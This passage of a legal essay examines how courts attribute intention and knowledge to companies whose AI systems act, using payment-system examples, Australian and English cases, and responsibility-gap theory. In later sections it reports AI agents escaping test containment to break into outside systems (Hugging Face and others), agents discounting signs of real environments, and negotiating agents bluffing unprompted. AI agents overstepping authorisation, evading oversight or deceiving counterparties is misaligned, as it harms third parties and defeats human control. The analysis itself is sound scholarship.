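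| Knowledge | The system could not work as it does unless the company knew the fact | The company knew that suppliers can be suspended, but not that this one was |
| Recklessness | The company knows its system creates a risk, and carries on unreasonably | Possible, if nothing in the system blocks such payments |

One of Bant's examples shows the same limit on knowledge. National Exchange sent shareholders unsolicited offers to buy their shares for much less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, yet 257 people accepted. The scheme could make money only if some recipients failed to understand the offer, so National Exchange must have known that such people existed, though it didn't need to know who they were.

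A company can be judged reckless because a risk was obvious, or because it did nothing to correct repeated harm. Between 2015 and 2019, companies in the AMP financial group used automated systems to charge dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. AMP knew that customers die, but it had no working process for stopping the fees when they did. Bant argues that this may show recklessness and perhaps dishonesty, even if no employee knew about any particular dead customer.

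A company could still plead mistake, but it would have to show that the system had not worked as designed. In our example, the planner ignored the suspension record. If the company had instructed the planner to stop in such cases, and had tested that it did, the payment looks like a mistake. If the company had never provided for suspended suppliers, the system worked as designed, because the design did not include that check.

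### The college that removed its safeguards

The most important judicial support for this approach came in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). The High Court of Australia considered how a private college had enrolled students in online courses. The government paid each student's fee directly to the college, and the student then owed the government 120% of that fee unless they withdrew before a cut-off called the census date. Recruiting agents brought in more than 90% of the students and earned a 20% commission on the fee for each one who stayed past that date.

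The college knew that some agents misled people, or signed up people who lacked the language or computer skills to study online. It had two main safeguards. Staff phoned applicants, without the agent present, to check that they understood the debt and could manage the course, and the college withdrew students it could not contact. About half of all students left before the census date, many of them withdrawn because the college could not contact them.

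Agents disliked the checks and began sending applicants elsewhere. On 7 September 2015, the college began letting applicants phone in with the agent beside them and stopped withdrawing students it could not reach. Its income from the loan scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. Roughly 6,000 students enrolled under the new process and passed the first census date. Of these, 86.5% never logged in to the learning system, compared with 27.9% before the change.

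The consumer regulator sued the college under a law against unconscionable conduct, which can apply to a "system of conduct" even if the regulator identifies no individual victim. The college argued that it had never intended its agents to misbehave. All seven judges ruled against the college. The High Court of Australia's official summary of the ruling, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), says the court held that the college's system was unconscionable. It mentions no general theory of how companies form intentions.

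Two judges did discuss such a theory. Gordon J adopted Bant's central claim and wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". She found that the college had removed the controls to keep unsuitable students enrolled and so raise its revenue. She differed slightly from Bant in saying that the court should infer the college's intention from the design of its system. Bant holds that no inference is needed, because the intention lies in the system itself.

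Edelman J also drew on Bant's work, but his version, "systems liability", is narrower. A company can be held responsible for what automated processes do as part of a system only if the system was built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. He also thought that talking about a company's actions and intentions was a useful way to explain legal rules, whereas Bant thinks a company really is more than the sum of its employees.

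Edelman J was also stricter about intention, holding that a company intends a result only if it chooses it as an end or as a means to an end, not if it merely foresees it. The company doesn't have to want the result. Someone who flies to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go there, even if it is the last place they want to be. Similarly, the college did not want misconduct for its own sake, but it chose more unsuitable enrolments as its means of making more money.

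Commentators disagree about how many judges support the theory. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Steward J and Beech-Jones J as supporting Gordon J's reasoning. With Edelman J's related approach, that would make four of the seven judges. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, calls their endorsement only "arguable" and accepts that the Court's support for the model was partial, because it decided only the issues before it. The law the Court was applying did not require proof of intention, so the judges' remarks are weaker authority for crimes that require it.

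In the same case, the Court also used the older approach of finding fault in a person. It held that Mr Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, was knowingly involved because he knew the essential facts and took part. The parent company was liable through him. A court can therefore look for a company's intention in its systems and still hold individual managers responsible.

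Cheong argues that English courts are already moving in this direction without saying so, citing *Chandler*, *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, which concern when a parent company owes a duty of care to people harmed by a subsidiary's operations. These cases do direct attention to how a corporate group runs its business, but they are about negligence, which a claimant can prove without showing that anyone knew or intended anything. In *Veranova*, which did depend on dishonesty, the judge still looked for a dishonest person. So English courts may be starting to look at systems when they decide negligence, but there is little sign yet that they do so when they decide dishonesty.

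### Software as part of the company's mind

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's mind can include things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone with a poor memory relies on. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Bant considers the two approaches close, but says Diamantis infers a company's mental states from its behaviour as if it were human, whereas systems intentionality locates them in the systems themselves.

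Their theories differ more over the suspended supplier. For Bant, the design of the payments system shows only that the company knew some suppliers get suspended. But if the supplier database counts as part of the company's memory, the company knew that this supplier was suspended.

Courts have also had to find a state of mind behind automated decisions, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's trading program had too few orders to calculate a market price, so it used a price its programmer had set in advance and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

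The program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The majority therefore looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price as a precaution and did not know that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

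The majority's rule makes sense when a programmer has chosen the action in advance. That is true of the scaffold's code for resubmitting rejected invoices, but not of the planner's proposal to pay the packaging firm. Neither the scaffold's programmers nor the people who trained the model had heard of the firm. Making the model deterministic wouldn't change this, because engineers can often set up a language model to give the same answer every time without choosing what that answer is.

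If courts applied the rule to the planner anyway, they would nearly always find that nobody knew anything relevant. A company could then avoid having knowledge attributed to it by handing its decisions to a model. The trial judge in *Quoine* left open what should happen when a computer could be said to have a mind of its own. For a compound system, a court could sensibly start by finding out which component determined the outcome. If the payment went ahead because of a rule in the scaffold, the programmer's knowledge is relevant. If it went ahead because of a choice the planner made, the court would do better to ask Lord Mance's question or examine how the company designed and supervised the system.

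### Can anyone deceive an automated process?

A company's state of mind also matters when it is the victim. In English law, someone who sues for fraudulent misrepresentation must show that they relied on a false statement. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) describes how the Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid out about £1.4 billion on 4,170 tax refund claims between 2012 and 2015. Traders had exploited confusion about who owned shares when a dividend was paid, so that more than one party could claim back tax paid only once. SKAT sued in England in *SKAT v Solo Capital* and lost.

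The employee who processed the claims did not have to assess whether they were true, so the court found that no human had relied on them. English law also recognises "systemic reliance", which means that a computer system can rely on a statement if its designers built it to act on the assumption that the statement is true. SKAT did not prove that its designers had done this. Its system paid any claim in the correct form, and the judge described its controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". The traders' exploitation of the system did not amount to deceiving SKAT. The Court of Appeal is due to hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

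If the packaging firm lied about delivering the 400 crates, our company would be in a stronger position. Its reviewers have to decide whether the goods arrived, and the scaffold stops the payment if two of them find that they didn't. The design makes the payment depend on a particular fact, and the trace would show what each reviewer concluded. But if the scaffold resubmitted every rejected invoice until it passed, the firm could argue that the company would have paid regardless of what it was told.

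The decision gives companies a reason to keep good records of what their software checks. It can also seem harsh, because weaker controls made it harder to prove that anyone had deceived SKAT, even though weak controls often attract fraud.

### Measuring what a company knows

Suppose the regulator's notice went straight into the supplier database and no employee ever read it. Under every person-based doctrine, the company didn't know about the suspension. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure a company's knowledge by how cheaply and reliably it can establish a fact. Each available procedure for doing so receives a score:

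score = 1 / (1 + cost / reference cost) × (1 − error rate)

The cost can be time or computing resources, and the reference cost sets what counts as quick. If several steps could go wrong independently, the procedure's chance of success is the product of the steps' individual chances. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. If that score reaches a threshold chosen for the legal context, the company counts as knowing the fact.

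If finding the suspension takes two seconds and the reference time is a minute, the first part of the formula is 1 / (1 + 2/60), or about 0.97. If retrieval misses 4% of suspensions, a model misreports 3% of the records it receives, and a final check goes wrong 2% of the time, the procedure succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.91. The score is then 0.88, so the company passes a threshold of 0.8. If the notice were in a filing cabinet and took 20 minutes to find, the score would be below 0.05 even with a perfect search.

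Perrier distinguishes actual knowledge, which requires the company to have carried out a reliable procedure, from constructive knowledge, which requires only that it had one available. Our company retrieved the record, but the planner didn't use it and nothing checked the result. That looks more like constructive knowledge, meaning the company ought to have known. A law against *knowingly* paying a suspended supplier may require more than constructive knowledge. But if a manager had switched off a two-second check because it delayed too many payments, Perrier would treat this as possible evidence of wilful blindness, which courts often regard as equivalent to knowledge.

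The result depends heavily on numbers that someone has to choose. If the reference time is ten seconds instead of a minute, the score falls to 0.76 and the company no longer counts as knowing. Perrier suggests that regulation could set the thresholds, but no court has set one yet.

Another difficulty is that a company might benefit from testing its software less. Perrier recommends using a cautious estimate of the error rate, which gets closer to the measured rate as the number of tests grows. If retrieval misses 4% of suspensions in 1,000 tests, the standard formula in the paper gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 7.9%. With the same miss rate in only 100 tests, that limit is 16.2%. A company that tests less therefore gets a lower score and appears to know less. Perrier regards a failure to test as a fault in itself, but courts would need to stop companies from using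 it as a defence.

### Effects that nobody chose

A system can have effects that nobody adopted it for. Our company's programmers presumably wrote the resubmission code to rescue valid invoices, but the system running that code also paid most of the test invoices that lacked proof of delivery. Under Bant's test for specific intention, a court could therefore find that the company intended to make those payments.

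Edelman J's definition works better here. We can ask whether the system would still have served its purpose without the bad effect. If the company had refused every undelivered order, the code could still have rescued valid invoices, so the bad payments were a side effect. But the college's new process would have brought in little extra money without unsuitable students. Of the A$54 million in fees that the college claimed and kept for students enrolled under that process, about A$46 million was for students who passed the census date without ever logging in.

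By this standard, AMP is a harder case than Bant suggests. Its fee system would have made money without charging dead customers, so those charges may at first have been a side effect as well. Bant's argument is stronger for the period after AMP learned of the problem and kept deducting fees. Our company would be in a similar position if it saw the test results and left the resubmission code running. It would then be reckless, and a court might eventually conclude that it had chosen to accept bad payments to keep the queue short.

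### Does intention become foresight?

If courts can infer a company's intention from what its system predictably does, intention may come to mean little more than foreseeability. Some lawyers already describe *Productivity Partners* this way. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* advises that a company's intentions are irrelevant if its system creates a foreseeable risk and the risk materialises. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* makes the narrower point that the regulator did not need evidence that decision makers wanted students to suffer.

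Ashurst's reading is compatible with a demanding idea of intention, since people can intend things they don't want. Sparke Helmore's reading may be reasonable advice about unconscionable conduct, but it would be a bad rule for fraud. Nearly every large payments system will foreseeably pay some invoices it shouldn't. If foreseeability were enough for intention, the distinction between fraud and negligence that Dias defended in *Veranova* would disappear. Gordon J's reasoning leaves some room for equating the two, because she inferred from the "inevitable consequence" of the college's changes that the college meant to produce it. Edelman J's reasoning guards against this by treating foresight only as evidence of what a company chose.

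Much also depends on where a court draws the boundaries of the system. Taken alone, AMP's fee software kept charging until someone stopped it. Bant includes the missing checks and audits in the system, which makes the charges to dead customers look more like a choice. A prosecutor in our case could likewise describe a planner that missed a record, or a company that let software spend its money without any rule to block suspended suppliers. The second description is fairer if the company had time to notice that the rule was missing and could have added it cheaply.

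AI systems can also develop ways of working that nobody at the company adopted. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face used message boards and conventions of their own. Under Edelman J's approach, a court would have to decide whether the attack arose out of the system that OpenAI had authorised. In Bant's view, an informal practice can show a company's intention once the company has made it part of how it works. That would be hard to prove for conventions that were only days old.

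## Intent when the AI acted and no person meant it

Nobody at OpenAI told its AI agents to attack Hugging Face. In the payments system, nobody meant to pay a suspended supplier, but the planner received the record of the suspension and proposed the payment anyway. If the planner were an employee, a court would ask what the employee knew and intended. Legal scholars disagree about whether a court can ask the same about an AI component and use the answer against the company.

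### Objective standards for makers and users

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do. A company might therefore escape laws that require intention if it gives the work to software. Ayres and Balkin compare an AI program to a legal agent who has no intentions but creates risks for other people. In general, they argue, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program instead of a person. Those who design, maintain and use the program would have to act reasonably, even where the law would require proof of recklessness, knowledge or purpose if a human had done the same thing.

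Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model that invents a list of someone's crimes has no such state of mind, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers were careless, as with a defective product. The demanding standard exists because fear of lawsuits could stop people from saying valuable things. A program has no such fear, so they see no reason to extend the protection to it.

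The companies behind the program can be deterred, though, and might block accurate answers to avoid being sued. The proposal is also hard to extend to crime, where intent and knowledge often separate an offence from an accident. If a prosecutor had to prove only that a company was careless with its software, the company could receive a conviction meant for deliberate wrongdoers. Dias worried about this mislabelling in *Veranova*. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal for defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. If it were applied to our imaginary crime of knowingly paying a suspended supplier, a court would ask whether the company should have built a better check instead of what the company knew.

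### Intent as a way to allocate responsibility

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, object that the law has never needed to know what anyone was actually thinking. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that software makes without a human reviewing them at the time.

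Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool courts use to decide which promises are binding, how much blame someone deserves and when to impose stricter duties. An AI system's conduct can therefore count as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while a person or company answers for it. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the opposite view, but Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume, "where necessary", that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

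Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents show the signs from which courts usually infer intent. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system. Across 50 trials, the researchers introduced missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different task and almost never repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four faults occurred together, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to try a different approach, such as another programming language.

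In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had to keep costs low and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. They reached agreement every time, usually in less than half the permitted rounds. They proposed terms that were not in their instructions, and they bluffed without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits.

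These results are good evidence that AI agents can adapt their methods to a goal, but weaker evidence of an intention to do wrong. The faults made the server harder to build but gave the agent no reason to think it should stop. In a hacking case, a court would want to know whether an agent carries on after learning that it has no permission. Claude Code also designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI tool was assessing AI behaviour.

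They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how independently it acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The last two are puzzling as signs of intent, because a payment is no more deliberate when nobody can explain it or when it is made in a hospital. They may be good reasons to make a company pay for harm, but a legislature could do that openly through strict liability, which requires no fault, without calling the conduct intentional.

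Gervais and Nay also consider the objection that their approach effectively makes AI systems legal persons. They reply that a finding of intent for one legal purpose does not carry over to others, that a human or company remains responsible, and that the AI system gains no rights. This seems right. If the planner bluffed while negotiating with a supplier, the company could be liable for the false statement without the planner becoming a legal person. Gervais and Nay refuse, however, to attribute criminal intent to an AI system, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. For crimes, they would consider whether the people who deployed it were reckless.

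### An AI system's goals as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use the AI system's behaviour as evidence of what people did wrong. They use the system's goals to infer what its makers intended, its ability to predict outcomes to infer what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards to infer how careful they were. A court would draw a graph with arrows showing how developers, users and AI systems influenced one another. It would give each arrow a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, according to how much it matters for liability. AI systems appear in the graph, but only people and organisations can be liable.

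In one example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer had rewarded CreatorBot mainly for collecting data quickly, CreatorBot had logged a high probability of infringement before going ahead, and its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. In that case, the developer's arrow would be heavy and the user's light. If the user had also told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

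This method suits compound systems because it covers the scaffold as well as the models. For instance, letting CreatorBot start other programs without the user's approval counts against the developer. But Mukherjee and Chang let the judge or jury assign the weights, so two courts could draw the same graph and reach opposite verdicts.

Using goals as evidence of intent has a more serious problem. Mukherjee and Chang describe an AI system's goal as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". That description fits a reward that someone designed to encourage copyright infringement, but not the goal of clearing the queue, which nobody deliberately gave the payments system. A goal that nobody chose may show that a company was careless, but it can't show what the company intended.

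### Why computer crime laws fit badly

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The table compares some of its offences with those in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

| Offence | What someone must have intended or known | What recklessness can cover |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | Nothing |
| US: sending damaging code | Knowingly sending the code and intending damage | Nothing |
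| US: damage resulting from access | Intentional access without authorisation | The damage |
| UK: unauthorised access | Intent to gain access, knowing it is unauthorised | Nothing |
| UK: impairing a computer | Knowingly doing an unauthorised act | The impairment |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the CFAA would probably prohibit a human from doing what the AI agents did. The agents carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days, but no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. HSF Kramer adds that OpenAI said it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. As of 30 July 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird had found no criminal CFAA cases about autonomous hacking by AI agents.

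Recklessness better describes what people at OpenAI may have done wrong. They deliberately switched off some of the filters that normally stop models from hacking, and they left the test environment with one indirect route to the internet. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that this gives prosecutors a plausible case under the CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage. But as the table shows, that offence also requires the access itself to be intentional.

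Two cited cases don't solve the problem of finding intent when an AI acted and no person meant it. In *United States v. Morris*, a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a civil case, a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged a car's system. Morris built his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the car, so both meant to gain access even if neither wanted the damage.

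HSF Kramer sees the same obstacle in the British offence of impairing a computer. The Act covers someone who causes another to do an unauthorised act, which could include using an AI agent, but that person must know about the act. Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether there should be an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do this kind of harm. Gervais and Nay suggest something similar for high-risk uses, but warn that a broad offence could discourage innovation. A narrow offence would meet Horder's demand for fair labelling, because the company would not be labelled a hacker.

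Victims who want compensation may not need a new law. HSF Kramer expects ordinary negligence claims to raise fewer difficulties, because a court can ask whether the company owed the victim a duty of care and whether its poor safeguards caused the loss. It is less certain whether a company is automatically liable for what an AI agent does, as employers often are for their employees.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

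Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. As Cohen and colleagues report, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. Anthropic found the break-ins when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

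Anthropic has a stronger case than OpenAI that it lacked intent. OpenAI's staff chose to remove safeguards, whereas Anthropic's staff apparently didn't know that the models could reach real targets. Anthropic seems to have been negligent, rather than reckless, in how it set up and checked the tests.

A human tester who attacks a real server, sincerely believing it is part of an exercise, doesn't intend unauthorised access. For the same reason, a court looking for intent in the AI system would have trouble finding it in Claude. But Anthropic concluded in its September assessment that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which in a person would look like recklessness. By contrast, some of the OpenAI agents wrote that what they were doing was outside their task and unethical, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an AI agent's conduct could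 establish criminal intent, these statements would be important evidence against OpenAI.

### What earlier incidents change

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an AI agent to hack someone, the user's intent is clear. If the user gives vague instructions, a court may ask how foreseeable the hacking was. Intent is hardest to prove when the agent does something neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated. The argument that nobody could have anticipated the act is weaker if similar things have happened before, especially if the company ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to find it harder to plead ignorance after the publicity about Hugging Face. Anthropic's break-ins had probably happened before that warning, since Anthropic found them by reviewing past tests.

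Still, a company that knows AI agents sometimes break out of tests knows only of a risk. That knowledge can make the company reckless, but it doesn't show that the company intended to enter a particular computer. Similarly, knowing that suppliers sometimes get suspended is different from knowing that the packaging firm was suspended. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, though, a company that suspected a break-in and refused to check its logs might count as knowing about it.

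A company that learns of the access and lets it continue is in an even worse position. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil case, Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI-powered browser kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. According to Alston & Bird, the judge focused on the continued access rather than on whether a human had directed each visit.

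Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced safeguards, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. This record can show that a company took care, but it can also prove that the company knew about the danger, so it helps the company most if the precautions were adequate.

An executive order of June 2026 told the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it did not change the intent those offences require.

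### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI faced at least two lawsuits in California over the attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the earlier one on 29 September, and OpenAI calls it "completely without merit". Farrell (2026) reported the later suit in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, and Cedar News' *Californien sagsøger OpenAI* (2026) names the state as the plaintiff.

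LASST relies on a California law against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. Its complaint alleges both that the AI agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or through wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The second allegation depends on what OpenAI knew about earlier events. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that AI agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken administrator control of the shared package store on 26 June. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The staff who noticed the message boards in May and the leaders who handled the July outage knew different things. A court could therefore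 find that OpenAI knew more if it combined employees' knowledge, as in the Bank of New England case, than if it looked for a single person who understood the whole situation.

Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It must also show that it suffered an injury of its own, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack.

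LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through AI agents. It is not asking for damages. If LASST won and another group of AI agents broke out, the court would again have to decide what OpenAI knew.

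## Responsibility when no part of the system is enough

A court might find that no single person at OpenAI knew enough, just as none of the 700 AI agents clearly determined whether the attack went ahead. Hugging Face would still have suffered a break-in. Responsibility can be missing for different reasons, though writers often call such a case a "responsibility gap" or "responsibility void" and treat the terms as equivalent.

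### How responsibility goes missing

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Manufacturers and operators are normally held responsible for what a machine does, but Matthias thought nobody could predict, even in principle, what a learning machine would do, so nobody could fairly be held responsible for it. He concluded, in a passage that List quotes, that society must either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

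List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, because a company that releases a machine it knows it can't predict has at least chosen to take that risk. List prefers the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a responsibility gap exists when something with only minimal agency does an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who did the same thing would have been. The payment to the suspended supplier may fit this definition. An employee who ignored the suspension record, as the planner did, would deserve blame, and neither the clerk nor the approver was at fault. There is no gap, though, if the company itself is fully responsible.

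Responsibility can also be lost when many people each contribute a little to a harm. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it predates AI. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the company, but *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) recounts that the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (Storrs-Fox) describes the same pattern in Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but many of them contributed little, worked under pressure or only partly understood the situation.

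A harm for which nobody is responsible does not always leave a responsibility gap. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre where the pedestrians, the police and the council did nothing wrong, so nobody should be held responsible, any more than for an earthquake. He also warns against concluding that a group must be responsible just because its members' shares seem too small, since it may simply be an unfortunate fact about morality that responsibility sometimes falls short.

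Logicians use a more exact definition, which doesn't depend on how bad the harm was. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. If nobody could have, there is a void. In many American states, a prisoner facing execution can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, and DNA evidence later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The governor had no power to overrule the board, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused.

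This test is stricter than the one for settling an outcome. If the governor would have agreed, the board settled the execution, but it still could not have guaranteed a different result.

The payments system has the same structure when it wrongly leaves an honest supplier unpaid. If the reviewers reject a valid invoice, the approver never sees it, and no single reviewer could have guaranteed payment. A wrongful payment is different, because the planner and the approver could each have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that each party may then blame the other. So although adding vetoes makes it easier to find someone responsible for a wrongful payment, it also makes it harder to do so when a valid invoice goes unpaid.

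Changing the order of decisions sometimes removes a void. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that must present a woman and a man in matching colours. If all three choose their costumes separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. But no order helps in the clemency case. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that, in settings like the discursive dilemma, a procedure must be a dictatorship if it has no voids and never makes different members responsible for different aspects of the result. Other kinds of procedure can avoid voids without a dictator, but Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for voids is computationally hard, even when each party acts only once in a fixed order.

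### Do gaps matter?

The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a real problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises this deflationary view as the claim that existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. For example, if a driverless car breaks someone's leg and an insurer pays for the treatment and lost wages, it may matter little whether anyone deserved blame.

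But people who have suffered harm often want more than money. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on research into public services to list four remedies: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, paying compensation and guaranteeing that it won't happen again. If nobody is guilty, a company can still provide all of these except punishment. The philosopher John Danaher has called the lack of a suitable target for punishment a retribution gap. Königs's view is therefore convincing about compensation and repair, but it requires people to accept that sometimes nobody deserves punishment, which may be correct but is harder to tell a victim.

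### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias. They offer a proof that, once the AI in certain systems is autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among the members can meet four basic requirements, or axioms:

- **Attributability.** A member can be responsible for an outcome only if its actions affect how likely that outcome is.
- **Foreseeability bound.** A member's share of responsibility can't exceed the probability with which it could predict the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
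- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to systems that contain a feedback loop of people and AI, in which each member influences the next and the last influences the first. A single pass through the payments system, from planner to approver, has no such loop. If the company let the planner read the approver's refusals and revise its proposals, the planner, the reviewing panel and the approver would form a loop of three members, counting the panel as one.

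An AI member's autonomy here is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve. The second is how little one can infer about the AI member's beliefs from the supervisor's. The loop's autonomy is that of its least autonomous AI member.

Suppose it is 0.8. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then predict an outcome of the whole loop with a probability above 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The foreseeability bound therefore caps each share at 0.2, so three shares add up to at most 0.6. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which leaves at least 0.4 of the responsibility unassigned. Nobody outside the loop can take it, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only the loop's members affect.

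In general, a loop of *n* members with autonomy *a* can fill all the shares only if *n*(1 − *a*) is at least 1, which means that *a* can't exceed

1 − 1/*n*

This threshold, called the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.67 for a loop of three. The proof doesn't use non-vacuity, and it counts the AI members' shares as well as the humans'. In a loop of one person and two models at autonomy 0.8, the person bears at most 0.2. Another 0.4 falls on the models, which own nothing and can't be usefully punished.

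Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the formula to an imagined hospital system with an autonomy of 0.175, well below the threshold of 0.67, and to a trading system with 0.621, which is close to it. They also generated 3,000 random systems, all of which behaved as the formula predicts. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

They conclude that no amount of auditing or oversight can solve the problem unless it also reduces the AI's autonomy. A designer could instead remove the feedback loop, since the theorem doesn't apply without one. The threshold is also hard to reach, because in a loop of three, every AI member would have to act without human approval more than two-thirds of the time. Few companies would keep a payments planner that did this.

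### Problems with the proof

The theorem depends mostly on the foreseeability bound, which would create gaps even without any AI. Suppose three warehouse managers each think there is a 20% chance that some badly stored chemicals will catch fire, and none of them moves the chemicals. If there is a fire, the bound caps each manager's share of responsibility at 0.2, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. Yet it would be strange to say that nobody was responsible for 40% of the fire. The bound has even odder results for deliberate harm. If a gunman shoots at someone from a distance that gives him a 20% chance of hitting, and he kills them, he would be at most 20% responsible for the death.

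In negligence law, foreseeability helps to decide whether people are liable at all, and does not limit them to a percentage of the damages. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains, people breach their duty of care if they create an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. Even a 1% chance of a fatal fire can be an unreasonable risk if moving the chemicals is easy.

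Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound with a theory of proportional liability. But by their own description, that theory scales liability to the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm, which is useful when nobody can tell which of several factories made someone ill. It doesn't scale liability to how well a factory could have predicted the illness. The bound would also reward ignorance, since a company that never tested its system could predict less and would bear less responsibility.

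The size of the loop has a surprising effect too. The table keeps the autonomy at 0.8.

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Largest possible total of shares | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
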